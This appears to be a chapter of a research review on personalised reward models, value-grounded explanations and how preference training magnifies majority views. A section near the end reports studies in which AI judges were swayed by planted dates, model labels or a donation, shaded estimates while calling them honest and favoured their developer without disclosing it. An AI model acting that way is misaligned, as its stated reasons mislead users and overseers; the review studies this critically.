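*EVALUESTEER* tests whether a reward model can judge responses by one person's profile. Its researchers used about 94,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey to select 18 value profiles that cover all four corners of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They combined these with 16 style profiles, one for each combination of verbose or concise, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

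GPT-4o then wrote two responses to each of 24 questions, taking opposite positions on a survey statement without quoting it. For the question of whether family is important, for example, one response affirms its importance and the other plays it down. The researchers also had each response rewritten in the different styles. Each combination of profile and question produced six kinds of comparison for each of the four style dimensions, or

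18 × 16 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 comparisons

In four of the six kinds of pairs, the responses express different values, and the correct one fits the person's values. In the other two, both responses take the same position, and the correct one matches the person's preferred style. Four prompted language models and two conventional reward models judged the pairs. The table shows the accuracy of the best model.

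| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Full profile, with about 200 value statements and four style preferences | about 75% |
| Only the relevant value and style | over 99% |

Even the best model misjudged about a quarter of the pairs when it had the full profile, although it almost never failed when it had only the relevant facts. It could therefore interpret a value statement and match it to a response, but it often failed to find the relevant statement among 200 others or to keep the others from influencing its judgment.

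The figure of over 99% is partly due to how the researchers chose the test material. They kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 picked every correct response when given just the relevant facts. This makes the test fair, since a good judge can find the answer to every item, but it also removes cases in which the value is hard to apply. For example, if a user who cares about fairness asks about parking charges, a model must find that value in the profile and then work out which response fits it. Models would probably make mistakes on such questions even if they had only the relevant facts.

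Statements in a profile can also suggest different answers. One user said that God was not important in their life but held traditional views on raising children. On a question about religious belief, GPT-4.1 Mini first chose the response that affirmed faith. When it wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it picked out the statement about God and correctly chose the secular response. Writing out the reasoning raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when values were part of the profile, and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B's by 2 to 4 points. It did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding the relevant statement.

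### Style against values

The same study had six models choose between a response that expressed the person's values in a style they disliked and one that used their preferred style but fitted their values less well. The profile covered both values and style, and the instructions did not say which should take priority. On average, the models chose the preferred style about two-thirds of the time, a lead of 33 percentage points. The lead was largest, at 47 points, for a conventional Skywork model built on Qwen 3.

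The researchers suspected that listing so many value statements had weakened their effect, so they repeated the test with four value statements, at least one of them relevant, and four style preferences. The models still favoured style, probably because style is visible in every sentence, whereas judging whether a response fits a value takes interpretation.

Choosing style over values is not strictly a mistake when the profile doesn't rank them. Some people would rather read a concise answer they disagree with than a rambling one they agree with. But a reward model that favors style by default could train an assistant to argue against a user's values in the tone that user prefers, which might make the argument more persuasive. Developers can reduce the problem by stating which preference matters more, which raised accuracy in the experiments.

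### Inferring what a person wants

Few users will supply 200 statements about their values. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can judge responses by what a user has written in the past. It uses 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, asked by different people. Each question comes with about five criteria that describe what that person wants from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them.

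The best model, also Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right response in at most 75.9% of cases in any of the three areas. This is almost the same as the best result with a full profile in EVALUESTEER, but the models in this test received no information about the user, so the two results measure quite different things. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria often overlap with what most people want. For example, advice to talk openly with a supervisor may meet one user's criteria and also be good advice in general. Human raters also found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful, giving them an average of about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.9 for the right ones.

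The results with added information are more relevant to steerability. When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. But when the researchers gave reward models ten relevant posts from the user's history, accuracy fell below the baseline with no added information. They then trained a separate model to predict the criteria from those posts. With the predicted criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded this baseline.

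Both benchmarks therefore find that models can judge well when told what matters, but have difficulty inferring it from a larger body of information. Separating the task of inferring the criteria from that of applying them seems to help. It would also let users read the predicted criteria and correct them before the reward model applies them, which is much easier than correcting a wrong guess hidden inside a score.

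There is only thin evidence for Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark faithfully predicts how well a reward model will guide a policy. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and policy results was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when it trained a policy. Two earlier personalised benchmarks did worse, but with only six models, a correlation below about 0.89 could easily be due to chance. The smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest benchmark scores of the six but the second-best results on both measures.

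### Why demographic labels achieve less

These gains are much larger than those in Elle's study of survey opinions, where describing a demographic group barely changed the scores and often made the match worse. Several differences between the two kinds of study could explain the contrast.

The most obvious difference between a value profile and a demographic label is the information each adds to the prompt. A value profile describes what the person thinks, sometimes about the topic of the question itself. With only a label, such as an age group or a region, the model has to guess, and even a perfect guess about the group would be wrong for many of its members.

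The measures also differ. EVALUESTEER counts how often the right response scores higher, so a small shift in the scores counts as much as a large one if it reverses the ranking. Elle measured how closely scores matched a group's whole distribution of answers, a measure that a small shift would barely change.

Finally, the studies tested different models. Elle used conventional reward models from 2023, which had not been trained to read descriptions of people. In EVALUESTEER, prompted language models benefited most from information about values, while the conventional reward models did better on style. Training can teach conventional models to use information about users, though not reliably. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five kinds of personalised reward model on Llama 3.1 8B, adding user profiles improved 12 of 15 results, by up to 7 points. But on a smaller Llama model, profiles made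 10 of the 15 results worse.

The form of the request also matters. A prompt can say that the user comes from a certain country, ask the model to answer as a person from that country, or ask it to predict what people there would say. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports marked differences between these three approaches, consistent across model families. No study has yet tested the same reward models on the same response pairs with a demographic label and then with a value statement, so how much each contributes is unknown.

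Newer models react to cultural labels, within limits. *Jury Duty* (2026) describes a test in which image-capable models rated pictures using a Chinese or an American persona. The ratings moved in the expected direction, and the average error was smaller when the persona matched the culture of the picture (0.81 compared with 1.09). But on some Chinese pictures of food and drink, even with the strongest American persona, the models' ratings were more than a point higher than those of American raters. Adding detail to the persona made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were responding mainly to the name of the culture.

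Preference training may make models harder to steer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained language models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, in everyday decisions. At first the models could follow either side when told to. As training went on, they became worse at following the side that training did not favour, even on topics they had not been trained on.

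In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which response matched the requested value, which a steerable reward model has to do. Dierking and colleagues restored much of the lost steerability by training the models on this task alone, and the models mostly kept their new defaults. The study did not test reward models, and its training data were deliberately one-sided. But ordinary preference data also lean one way on many questions, so developers could check whether a reward model recognises unfamiliar values less well after training.

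### When a country is divided

A label is least informative when the people it describes disagree. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) evaluates reward models with national survey results, such as whether people approved of the United States re-establishing diplomatic relations with Cuba.

| Country | Approve | Disapprove | Don't know or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
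| Argentina | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mexico | 54% | 24% | 22% |

A benchmark with one right answer per culture would count "approve" as correct for both Argentina and Mexico. A reward model that always preferred an approving response would get a perfect score, yet among people who took a side, it would match the views of 91% of Argentines and only 69% of Mexicans. A reward model that predicted the Mexican split exactly would get the same score, so the benchmark would give developers no reason to prefer it. A response explaining that Mexicans are divided would count as wrong if the designated answer simply approved.

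Reward models can express the difference between the two countries. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the approving response should lead by ln(78/8), or 2.28 points, for Argentina and by ln(54/24), or 0.81 points, for Mexico. Both gaps produce the same ranking, which is all that accuracy measures. To credit a model for predicting Mexico's smaller gap, a benchmark has to compare the predicted shares with the real ones.

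This requires several people's votes on each question, and those votes also seem useful in training. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, fine-tuned a language model on 366 Indonesian value dilemmas, each with votes from five citizens. In 72 of the dilemmas, two answers tied for the most votes. The model reached 65.1% accuracy when trained on the majority's choice and 68.9% when trained on all five votes. Part of the gain may come from having five times as many training examples, and the model answered questions instead of scoring responses. Still, keeping the minority's votes did not reduce accuracy, even though accuracy does not measure how well a model describes disagreement.

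A reward model can predict each country's answers fairly closely and still misrepresent the difference between countries. Suppose 78% of people in Argentina and 54% in Mexico approve of something. One model predicts 66% in both countries, and another predicts 90% in Argentina and 42% in Mexico. Both models are off by 12 points in each country, but the first erases the 24-point difference and the second doubles it. Wu and Bodhwani describe a measure called Cultural Divergence Preservation that detects both errors, which they call flattening and caricature. They also warn that a small overall error can hide the loss of a minority view. If a group splits 70–20–10 and a model predicts 70–30–0, it misplaces only a tenth of the answers but gives no weight to a view that one person in ten holds.

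Even exact figures for how many Mexicans hold each view would not show what a particular Mexican user thinks. If the user has stated a view, the reward model should follow it rather than the majority's. Developers could test this with pairs of opposing responses and a user profile that conflicts with the majority view, such as a Mexican who disapproves of restoring relations with Cuba. If the user has given only a nationality, the two responses should get fairly close scores, and a response that sets out both positions could reasonably score higher than either.

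## Value-grounded explanations

Suppose a resident asks for access to come first, but the reward model scores a reply recommending broad expansion above one that keeps the present access. From the scores alone, the resident can't tell whether the model gave the priority no weight, misinterpreted it or scored the reply higher because it protects access after all. A value-grounded explanation gives the verdict, the value behind it and the circumstances in which that value applies. It might read, "This reply scores higher because it keeps the street open to disabled drivers, which matters here because they have no other route to their doors." The resident can then dispute the value, the circumstances or the facts separately.

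### Plausible, correct and faithful

An explanation can be good in three ways, and each needs its own test.

| Quality | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Readers find the explanation convincing | Ask people to rate it |
| Correct about the value | The value bears on these responses, in these circumstances, as described | Compare it with an independent standard, such as a professional code or the person who stated the value |
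| Faithful | The value named is what produced the verdict | Change what the explanation names, then something it leaves out, and see which change moves the verdict |

Suppose the reply with exemptions for disabled drivers leads by 1.5 points, and the explanation given is the exemptions. Developers replace the passage on exemptions with an equally long one about paving, and the lead only falls to 1.4. They then restore the exemptions but halve the rest of the reply, and the lead falls to 0.2. The model had mostly rewarded length, even though the explanation was plausible and exemptions do protect access.

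Definitions sometimes blur these qualities. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) lists 12 attributes of a good explanation. It defines plausibility as sounding right regardless of truth, but counts an explanation as faithful if either the model's computation or the evidence provided supports it. In the example, the exemptions are in the text, so the explanation would count as faithful because the evidence supports it, even though the model's computation does not.

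Nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model grading another model's reasoning has the same problem, because it receives only the text and cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification made up afterwards.

### Value Kaleidoscope

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made the first full attempt to tie judgements to explicit values. They started from 31,000 situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model of moral judgement. For each situation, GPT-4 listed the relevant values, rights and duties, about seven on average. It marked each as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on context, and wrote a short explanation. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries.

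"Value Kaleidoscope" uses the ValuePrism dataset to train Kaleido, a family of models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on four tasks. One of the paper's examples is telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings.

| Task | Output |
|---|---|
| Generate values | Honesty; the friend's well-being |
| Rate relevance | Honesty is relevant; economic well-being is not |
| Rate support | Honesty opposes the lie; the friend's well-being supports it |
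| Explain | For someone who values honesty, the truth may be better even if it hurts |

The output presents two opposing values without a verdict. The explanation is also conditional, so a reader who puts kindness first can accept its point about honesty and still tell the lie.

A reward requires a verdict, which Sorensen and colleagues reach by multiplying each value's relevance by the probability that it supports or opposes the action, then adding up the results for each side. Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and certainly opposes the lie, while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and certainly supports it. The totals are 0.9 against and 0.8 in favour, or 53% to 47%. Evenly spread totals like these also helped the researchers identify ambiguous moral scenarios and disputed social norms.

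Users can see how much each value contributed to the total, and they can set a value's weight to zero to exclude it. This breakdown is faithful by construction because the listed values and weights produced the verdict. The written explanations, which Sorensen and colleagues call post-hoc rationales, are not guaranteed to be faithful. Kaleido generates them as a separate task, so rewriting one would not change the total. The output also doesn't show why honesty's relevance is 0.9.

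This transparency came with lower accuracy. Without training on the test's labels, the summing method correctly classified 77.9% of one set of ethical cases and 48.2% of a set of social norms. Delphi, which was trained on such labels, reached 86.2% and 78.0%.

### What people made of Kaleido's values

Crowdworkers checked a tenth of ValuePrism. The three annotators unanimously rated 91% of the entries as good and unanimously accepted the labels of 87%. They suggested a missing value only 0.35% of the time, perhaps partly because it is hard to think of one on demand. In a separate comparison, annotators preferred the largest Kaleido system's list of values to GPT-4's 58% of the time. They also judged 94.8% of the Kaleido system's explanations to be good, compared with 94.7% of GPT-4's.

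The ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible and, less directly, that they are correct about the value. They can't show that the explanations are faithful, and they don't establish whose values the dataset covers. Sorensen and colleagues asked 613 people from varied social groups whether they agreed with a sample of the entries and found no significant differences between the groups, but all the respondents lived in the United States.

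Kaleido did worst on relevance. Its relevance scores correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who found a value relevant. The model had learned to predict whether GPT-4 would list a value, which differs from whether people find it relevant. The correlation may also be low because most of the listed values were relevant, which leaves little variation to predict. Still, the verdict depends on these scores as weights. Kaleido may correctly classify honesty as opposing the lie and friendship as supporting it, but give the wrong weight to each.

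Circumstances do affect its output. When one person kisses another, consent may support or oppose the act. If the situation specifies that the other person doesn't agree, consent opposes it. If the other person is ill, health becomes relevant and also opposes it. However, the label "depends on context" doesn't specify which fact the answer depends on. A resident would need to know that an objection holds only if there is no other route.

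A system that lists opposing values might also generate a respectable case for something terrible. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 extreme situations, half of them plainly good and half plainly bad, and the system produced no values that supported the bad ones or opposed the good ones. But a system that erred in 14% of such situations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors in 20.

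Later research has studied the conflicts between values more than the explanations. *ContextAdapt* discusses Value Kaleidoscope alongside ConflictScope, a 2026 project that constructs scenarios in which values compete and records which value a language model prioritizes. *ContextAdapt* itself keeps the value fixed and varies the setting.

### The right value for the circumstances

Professions have different rules about honesty. A doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. A lawyer owes a duty of honesty first to the court and then to the client. In *ContextAdapt*, 12 language models responded to 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. Three of the 12 also judged the responses, without being told which model had written each one. They assessed both the recommended action and the reason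 given for it against professional codes.

The actions matched the codes 95.9% of the time, but only 46.1% of the reasons cited the relevant professional rules. Another 42.1% appealed to a general principle such as honesty, and 10.7% to ordinary moral intuition. The remaining 1% or so cited another profession's rules, expressed uncertainty or gave no reason. So when an explanation fell short, it usually named a suitable value but not the circumstances that govern it.

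Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, itself one of the judges, cited the right rules most often, in 76.9% of its reasons, and Gemma 2 27B least often, in 25.6%. All three judges ranked the same models first and last, but one judge's average was 28.9% and another's was 50.6%, so the 46.1% figure is rough.

A further experiment varied the stakes but kept the professional rule the same. In the medical scenarios about honesty, Llama 3.1 70B acted appropriately every time when the consequences were serious and 8.8% of the time when they were minor. A doctor's duty to be open is the same in both cases, so an explanation that cited only this duty would leave out the effect of the stakes on the decision. These models chose actions rather than scoring responses, but developers could run the same check on a reward model by changing the stakes and comparing its scores with its stated reasons.

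### Asking the person

The person who holds a personal value is the authority on what it means, so no professional code settles what a resident means by respect or fairness. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built reward models from conversations in which people worked out what they meant by their values.

The participant names a value, judges whether a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour fit it, and explains why. A language model then generates a list of features the participant may be relying on and suggests others. The participant accepts or rejects these suggestions and can revise earlier answers. Next, the system presents the example it classifies with the least certainty for the participant to judge. The finished reward model is a language model that takes the entire conversation as input and classifies whether new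 behaviour fits the value.

In the first study, 21 participants judged whether an agent gathering apples on a shared farm was respectful. Together they used 12 features, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and only one pair of participants used the same set. In the second study, nine participants judged dilemmas for a self-driving car. The table shows average accuracy on scenarios not used in training.

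| Method | Respect on the farm | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and reasons, without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Separate neural network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

Reflection added 9 points in one study and 12 in the other, although the second gain is uncertain, with a range of 4 to 27 points. The comparison method also collected people's reasons, so the gain came from discussing them. The neural networks had 30 labelled examples from each person, while the conversations used four in the first study and six in the second. With 30 examples per person, the networks did better on the car dilemmas, where participants agreed more. On respect, a single network for everyone did no better than chance.

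The participants in these conversations gave their own reasons, which are a better standard of correctness than reasons GPT-4 supplies. But the system also influenced the participants, several of whom revised their idea of respect after reading its suggestions. Blair and colleagues regard this as helpful reflection, and it often may be, but a model that makes the same suggestions to everyone could also make people's values more alike.

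The finished reward model outputs only a label, so the participant doesn't learn which reason decided a case. Developers could test whether a reason mattered by removing it from the conversation. For example, they could remove "stay in your own orchard" and check whether the labels change in cases where an agent crosses a boundary.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Generative reward models write out their reasons, and several studies from 2026 compare those reasons with a reference. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and the other clinical. A reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but does so because it has bullet points. The paper calls this spurious correctness and measures it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons miss the decisive reasons in the reference.

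Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written reasons. Both picked the right response about 74% of the time, but RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 59% of its correct choices, and Qwen3-14B for 40%. When they used each model to train the same policy, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. They attribute this to the bad reasons, which is plausible, though two reward models can differ in many other ways.

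Training a model only on verdicts can make its reasons worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's rate of spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding correct verdicts only when their reasons also matched the reference reduced the rate to 29.2%. Verdict-only training made almost no difference to the smaller Qwen3-8B on the same dataset.

One weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for two datasets after being told which response was right, so those references are themselves justifications made up afterwards. It compiled the HelpSteer3 references from human reviews, but it also did the grading, which may help explain why its own rate on HelpSteer3, 5.6%, was the lowest of all the models tested.

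Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke people's written explanations into separate points and counted how many of them a model's own list of reasons matched. In one case, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips. The human expert noted that one response never named the product and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3 made both points and matched three of the expert's four points overall. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response but praised its emoji and layout, and matched none of the expert's points. The best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of people's reasons.

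A single list of reference reasons works better for a criterion like a length limit than for a contested value. Two annotators may both prefer car-free streets with exemptions, one because they want clean air and the other because the exemptions help disabled drivers. A model that gave the first reason would be marked wrong under the second annotator's list. Wang and colleagues avoided such cases in their creative-writing test by removing every item on which annotators disagreed, which reduced the test from 350 items to 207. A pluralistic version would keep each annotator's reasons separate and ask the model to explain the verdict from a stated point of view.

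### Checking an explanation without a reference

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) evaluates reasons without a reference. Its method, DeCert, gives each explanation three separate scores between 0 and 1, for whether its claims are sound, cover the important differences between the responses, and are enough to support the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of their product, so good coverage can't make up for false claims.

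The third score depends on what the explanation leaves open. Suppose clean air has a weight of 0.6 and access 0.4, and each comparison runs from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). The explanation establishes that A is better for clean air by at least 0.5 but doesn't mention access, where the difference could be anything. In the worst case for A, the total is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.1

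DeCert adds 1 to this and halves the result, which gives a score of 0.45. If the explanation also established that the two responses are equally good for access, the worst case would be 0.3 and the score 0.65. An explanation that leaves out a competing value therefore scores lower than one that addresses it.

The weights need a source, and residents disagree about them. Suppose A is better for clean air by 0.5 and B is better for access by 0.5. The same explanation then supports A if clean air is weighted 0.6 and access 0.4, and B if the weights are reversed. DeCert could still serve plural values if it took each resident's weights as an input.

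With the same source data, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DeCert averaged 64.1% on two benchmarks, compared with 60.9% for one trained only on verdicts. Its judgments were also more consistent when the order of the responses was swapped. But Sun and colleagues test whether the reasons justify the verdict, so a judge that chose a response for its length and then gave sound, complete reasons for it would still receive a full score.

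### Think-as-Locals

Asking the model for its reasons before its judgment might prevent this. In the study that introduced CARB, the ten-culture benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also developed Think-as-Locals, which trains a generative reward model to write cultural criteria before it judges two responses. For a question about tipping in China, a suitable criterion might be whether the response explains how the recipient would see the tip.

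Training uses GRPO with two rewards. The model receives +1 for the correct verdict and −1 for the wrong one. It also receives a reward for its criteria:

P(correct verdict, given the criteria) − P(correct verdict, without them)

If the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.55 without criteria and 0.80 after writing them, this reward is 0.25. Nobody has to write reference criteria, because the known verdict is enough to calculate the reward.

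Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 62.6% to 78.8%, ahead of the much larger Qwen3-235B at 76.0%. Most of the gain probably came from the training data, because a rival 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 75.5% when they retrained it on comparable data without their method. The remaining gain of about three points would come from the structured criteria and their reward.

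The second reward favours criteria that influence the verdict, which ratings of plausibility can't guarantee. But *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites research in which written reasoning strongly affected a model's answer without being faithful to how the model reached it. In Think-as-Locals, a model might prefer a response because it mentions China often, then write that a good response shows local knowledge. That criterion would make the preferred verdict more probable, and it would earn a reward whenever the verdict was correct. A criterion that simply described the favoured response would do the same. The formula doesn't penalise criteria for leaving out something that influenced the verdict.

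Two further experiments had mixed results. In the first, Zhang and colleagues repeated their test of whether scores respond to cultural content or to surface features such as labels and phrasing. After training, content mattered more, and surface features mattered much less when the model wrote its criteria first. This is good evidence that the method directs the model's attention to cultural content. But when they removed parts of the reward in the second experiment, accuracy fell most without the reward for correct verdicts. The reward for criteria mainly made the model's output more stable.

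These experiments changed the responses or the training. To test the criteria themselves, researchers could keep the responses the same and replace the criteria with those of another culture, or with their opposites. The verdict should then change, unless the model uses the criteria only to justify a verdict it has already reached. The same test would work for the principles that DeepSeek-GRM writes for itself.

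### Influences that explanations leave out

Most faithfulness tests on AI judges instead add something irrelevant and check whether the judge mentions it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six language models pairs of responses with invented labels, such as the year of writing, then swapped the labels without changing the text. The table shows how much the dates 1950 and 2025 shifted the models' verdicts on factual answers, and how often their written reasons mentioned the dates.

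| Judge | Shift in verdicts | Reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 57% |

A date can be relevant to a factual question, and a judge that openly relied on it would at least be giving a faithful explanation. The date matters less in creative writing, yet it shifted Gemma's verdicts by 31% and Qwen's by 29%, while Gemma mentioned it in 0% of cases and Qwen in 5%. These are older models, and *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) notes that many recent ones ignore planted hints, so it looks for influences from the models' own values.

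In one task, a user asks for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions that a good cause will get a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. An honest estimate should ignore the donation. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the side that helped the cause about 90% of the time, when 50% would be neutral. GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly describing it as honest. Qwen models were often open about aiming for the donation.

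The study's grading task is closest to the work of a reward model. AI agents chose the best of four answers, all written by the same model but labelled as coming from different ones. With no bias, each label would be chosen 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled as Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex favoured its own company on general questions but not on the proofs. Both agents also favoured labels of more capable models. In 1,000 runs, the agents never told the user that the labels had influenced their choices, although the researchers did not check the agents' private reasoning.

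An explanation can also be unfaithful when every statement in it is true. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 for research papers that would help a user decide whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it. The model cited this paper in 50% of answers when the new job was at Anthropic, the model's developer, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A reader who checked the citation would find a real paper that supports the claim it was cited for.

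A reward model could misuse a resident's values in the same way. If it favours broad expansion by default, it could search the resident's profile for a value that supports expansion and present that value as its reason. The reason would be genuine and relevant, but the model would have given the same verdict for another resident, with a different reason. A single explanation would not reveal this bias, which, as Betley and colleagues point out, appears only when many answers are compared. Giving the model profiles with opposite priorities would expose it.

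### Locking the evidence

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, offer a formal definition of a faithful explanation:

P(ranking, given the evidence and the explanation) = P(ranking, given the evidence)

The definition is too weak to use alone. If a judge always ranks the same texts the same way, the evidence already determines the ranking, and the equation holds whatever the judge writes. A judge that ranked summaries by length but wrote about accuracy would satisfy the definition.

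In a stricter test, Tapwal and colleagues show a judge the same two summaries with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or an impressive but meaningless badge, and measure changes in both the ranking and the explanation. Comparing the explanations reveals cases where the ranking stays the same but the reasons shift to fit the label. They found substantial effects of this kind.

The remedy has three stages. The judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations, under fixed headings such as accuracy and completeness. It then scores the summaries using only these notes, which it can no longer edit. Finally, it adds up the scores. This made rankings and explanations much more stable when the labels changed. For value judgements, the headings could be the resident's own value statements. The judge could still choose quotations to support the option it favours, but the score would have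 to be based on evidence that the resident can read.

### Looking inside the model

Most conventional reward models output a score but no text, so any explanation has to come from their internal workings. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRMBench, which tests what information is contained in h, the list of numbers whose weighted sum is the reward model's score. The researchers keep the model fixed and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from h whether a response is, for example, harmful or verbose. If the probe succeeds, h contains that information.

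The six dimensions are harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the easier version of the test, the researchers' own baseline reward model averaged 75.2%, and the best reward model in their main comparison reached 79.6%. Both were built on Llama 3.1. No model did best on all six dimensions.

A second method estimates which dimension a particular score relied on. It groups examples from each dimension into clusters and measures how close a new response's h is to the cluster centres. For instance, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb was close to the harmlessness clusters. The researchers treat a short distance as a sign that the score relied on that cluster's dimension, and a long distance from every cluster as a sign that the score is unreliable. When training ignored the unreliable scores, the resulting policy beat the starting model 62.5% of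 the time, compared with 57.3% when training used every score and 54.3% when it dropped the same number of scores at random.

The distances are some evidence of when to trust a score, but weaker evidence of why the model gave it. A reward model may represent verbosity accurately but give it no weight in the final sum. A response could then be close to a verbosity cluster even though verbosity didn't affect its score.

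Developers could check by shifting h in the direction the probe associates with a dimension and measuring how much the score changes. They could also extend the method from text quality to values, using labelled examples of honesty or tradition. If shifting h towards "protects access" raised the score of a reply about car-free streets, while shifting it towards "long" did not, the resident would have a reason to believe access had affected the score.

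## From reward to behaviour: whether plural values survive training

Even if a reward model predicts exactly how residents divide over car-free streets, an assistant trained on its scores may give nearly all of them the same answer, because training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour.

### How training magnifies a lead

The training objective, average reward minus τ times the distance from the starting model, has an exact solution, which Christian and colleagues ran backwards to infer a reward from two language models. For each response y to a prompt,

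trained probability of y = (starting probability of y) × e^(reward of y / τ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Call this distribution π*. For any policy π, the training objective can be rewritten as

−τ × (distance of π from π*) + a constant

The distance can't be less than zero, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does better.

In the earlier example of a city where 60% of choices favour response A over response B, A's reward is 0.41 points higher than B's. The table shows how often the trained policy would then give response A.

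| Penalty strength τ | Starting model gives A 50% of the time | Starting model gives A 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 54% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With two possible responses, the policy reproduces the raters' split only when τ, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1 and the starting model has no preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set τ between 0.01 and 0.1. It proves that training raises each response's share of support to the power 1/τ, then weights the result by the starting model's probability for that response. If τ is 0.1 and the starting model has no preference, an 80–20 split among the raters is raised to the tenth power and becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO),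 which does not use a separate reward model, has the same solution.

Training doesn't always exaggerate the majority. In the last column, a τ of 0.1 gives 54%, a more even split than the residents' own. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cautions that the result depends on the reward, the starting model and the human distribution used for comparison. It also distinguishes errors that more data could remove from the difference between π* and human opinion, which can remain however much data developers collect.

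A strong preference for the leading answer is often useful. If 10% of annotators choose a wrong date, the assistant should not give that date 10% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) defines a preference-matching policy as one whose outputs follow the probabilities that the reward model implies, but recommends such a policy only for questions without a single correct answer. Even on those questions, much of the variation in annotators' choices may be error. Slocum and colleagues note that favouring the majority then cancels out mistakes, as voting does.

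Raising τ to 1 would reduce the exaggeration but also hold the policy close to the starting model, as the 3% in the table shows. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty in two. One part, with strength α, rewards variety, and the other, with strength β, keeps responses plausible by the starting model's standards. The solution becomes

trained probability of y ∝ (starting probability of y)^(β/α) × e^(reward of y / α)

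When α is 1 and β is 0.1, the policy gives A 60% of the time if the starting model had no preference, and 50% of the time if the starting model gave A only 2% of the time.

In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this method produced more varied responses than DPO for the same loss of quality. Quality still fell as variety increased, and the best results came from settings between ordinary training and full proportionality. The main tests measured how much responses differed from one another, not how well they matched the opinions of a population.

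### Combining several scores

A reward model that gives several scores does not avoid the problem if developers average them before training. In the earlier set of three reward functions, two prefer A (broad expansion) to B (expansion with exemptions) and one prefers B, matching a population split two to one. Their average scores are 2.67 for A, 1.67 for B and 0.67 for C (current access). With equal starting probabilities and a τ of 0.1, the policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time.

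The average also depends on the scale of each function's scores, which a test of pairwise calibration does not measure. Multiplying all the third function's scores by ten leaves every preference unchanged, so the set is still perfectly calibrated, but B's average rises to 7.67 and the policy now almost always gives B.

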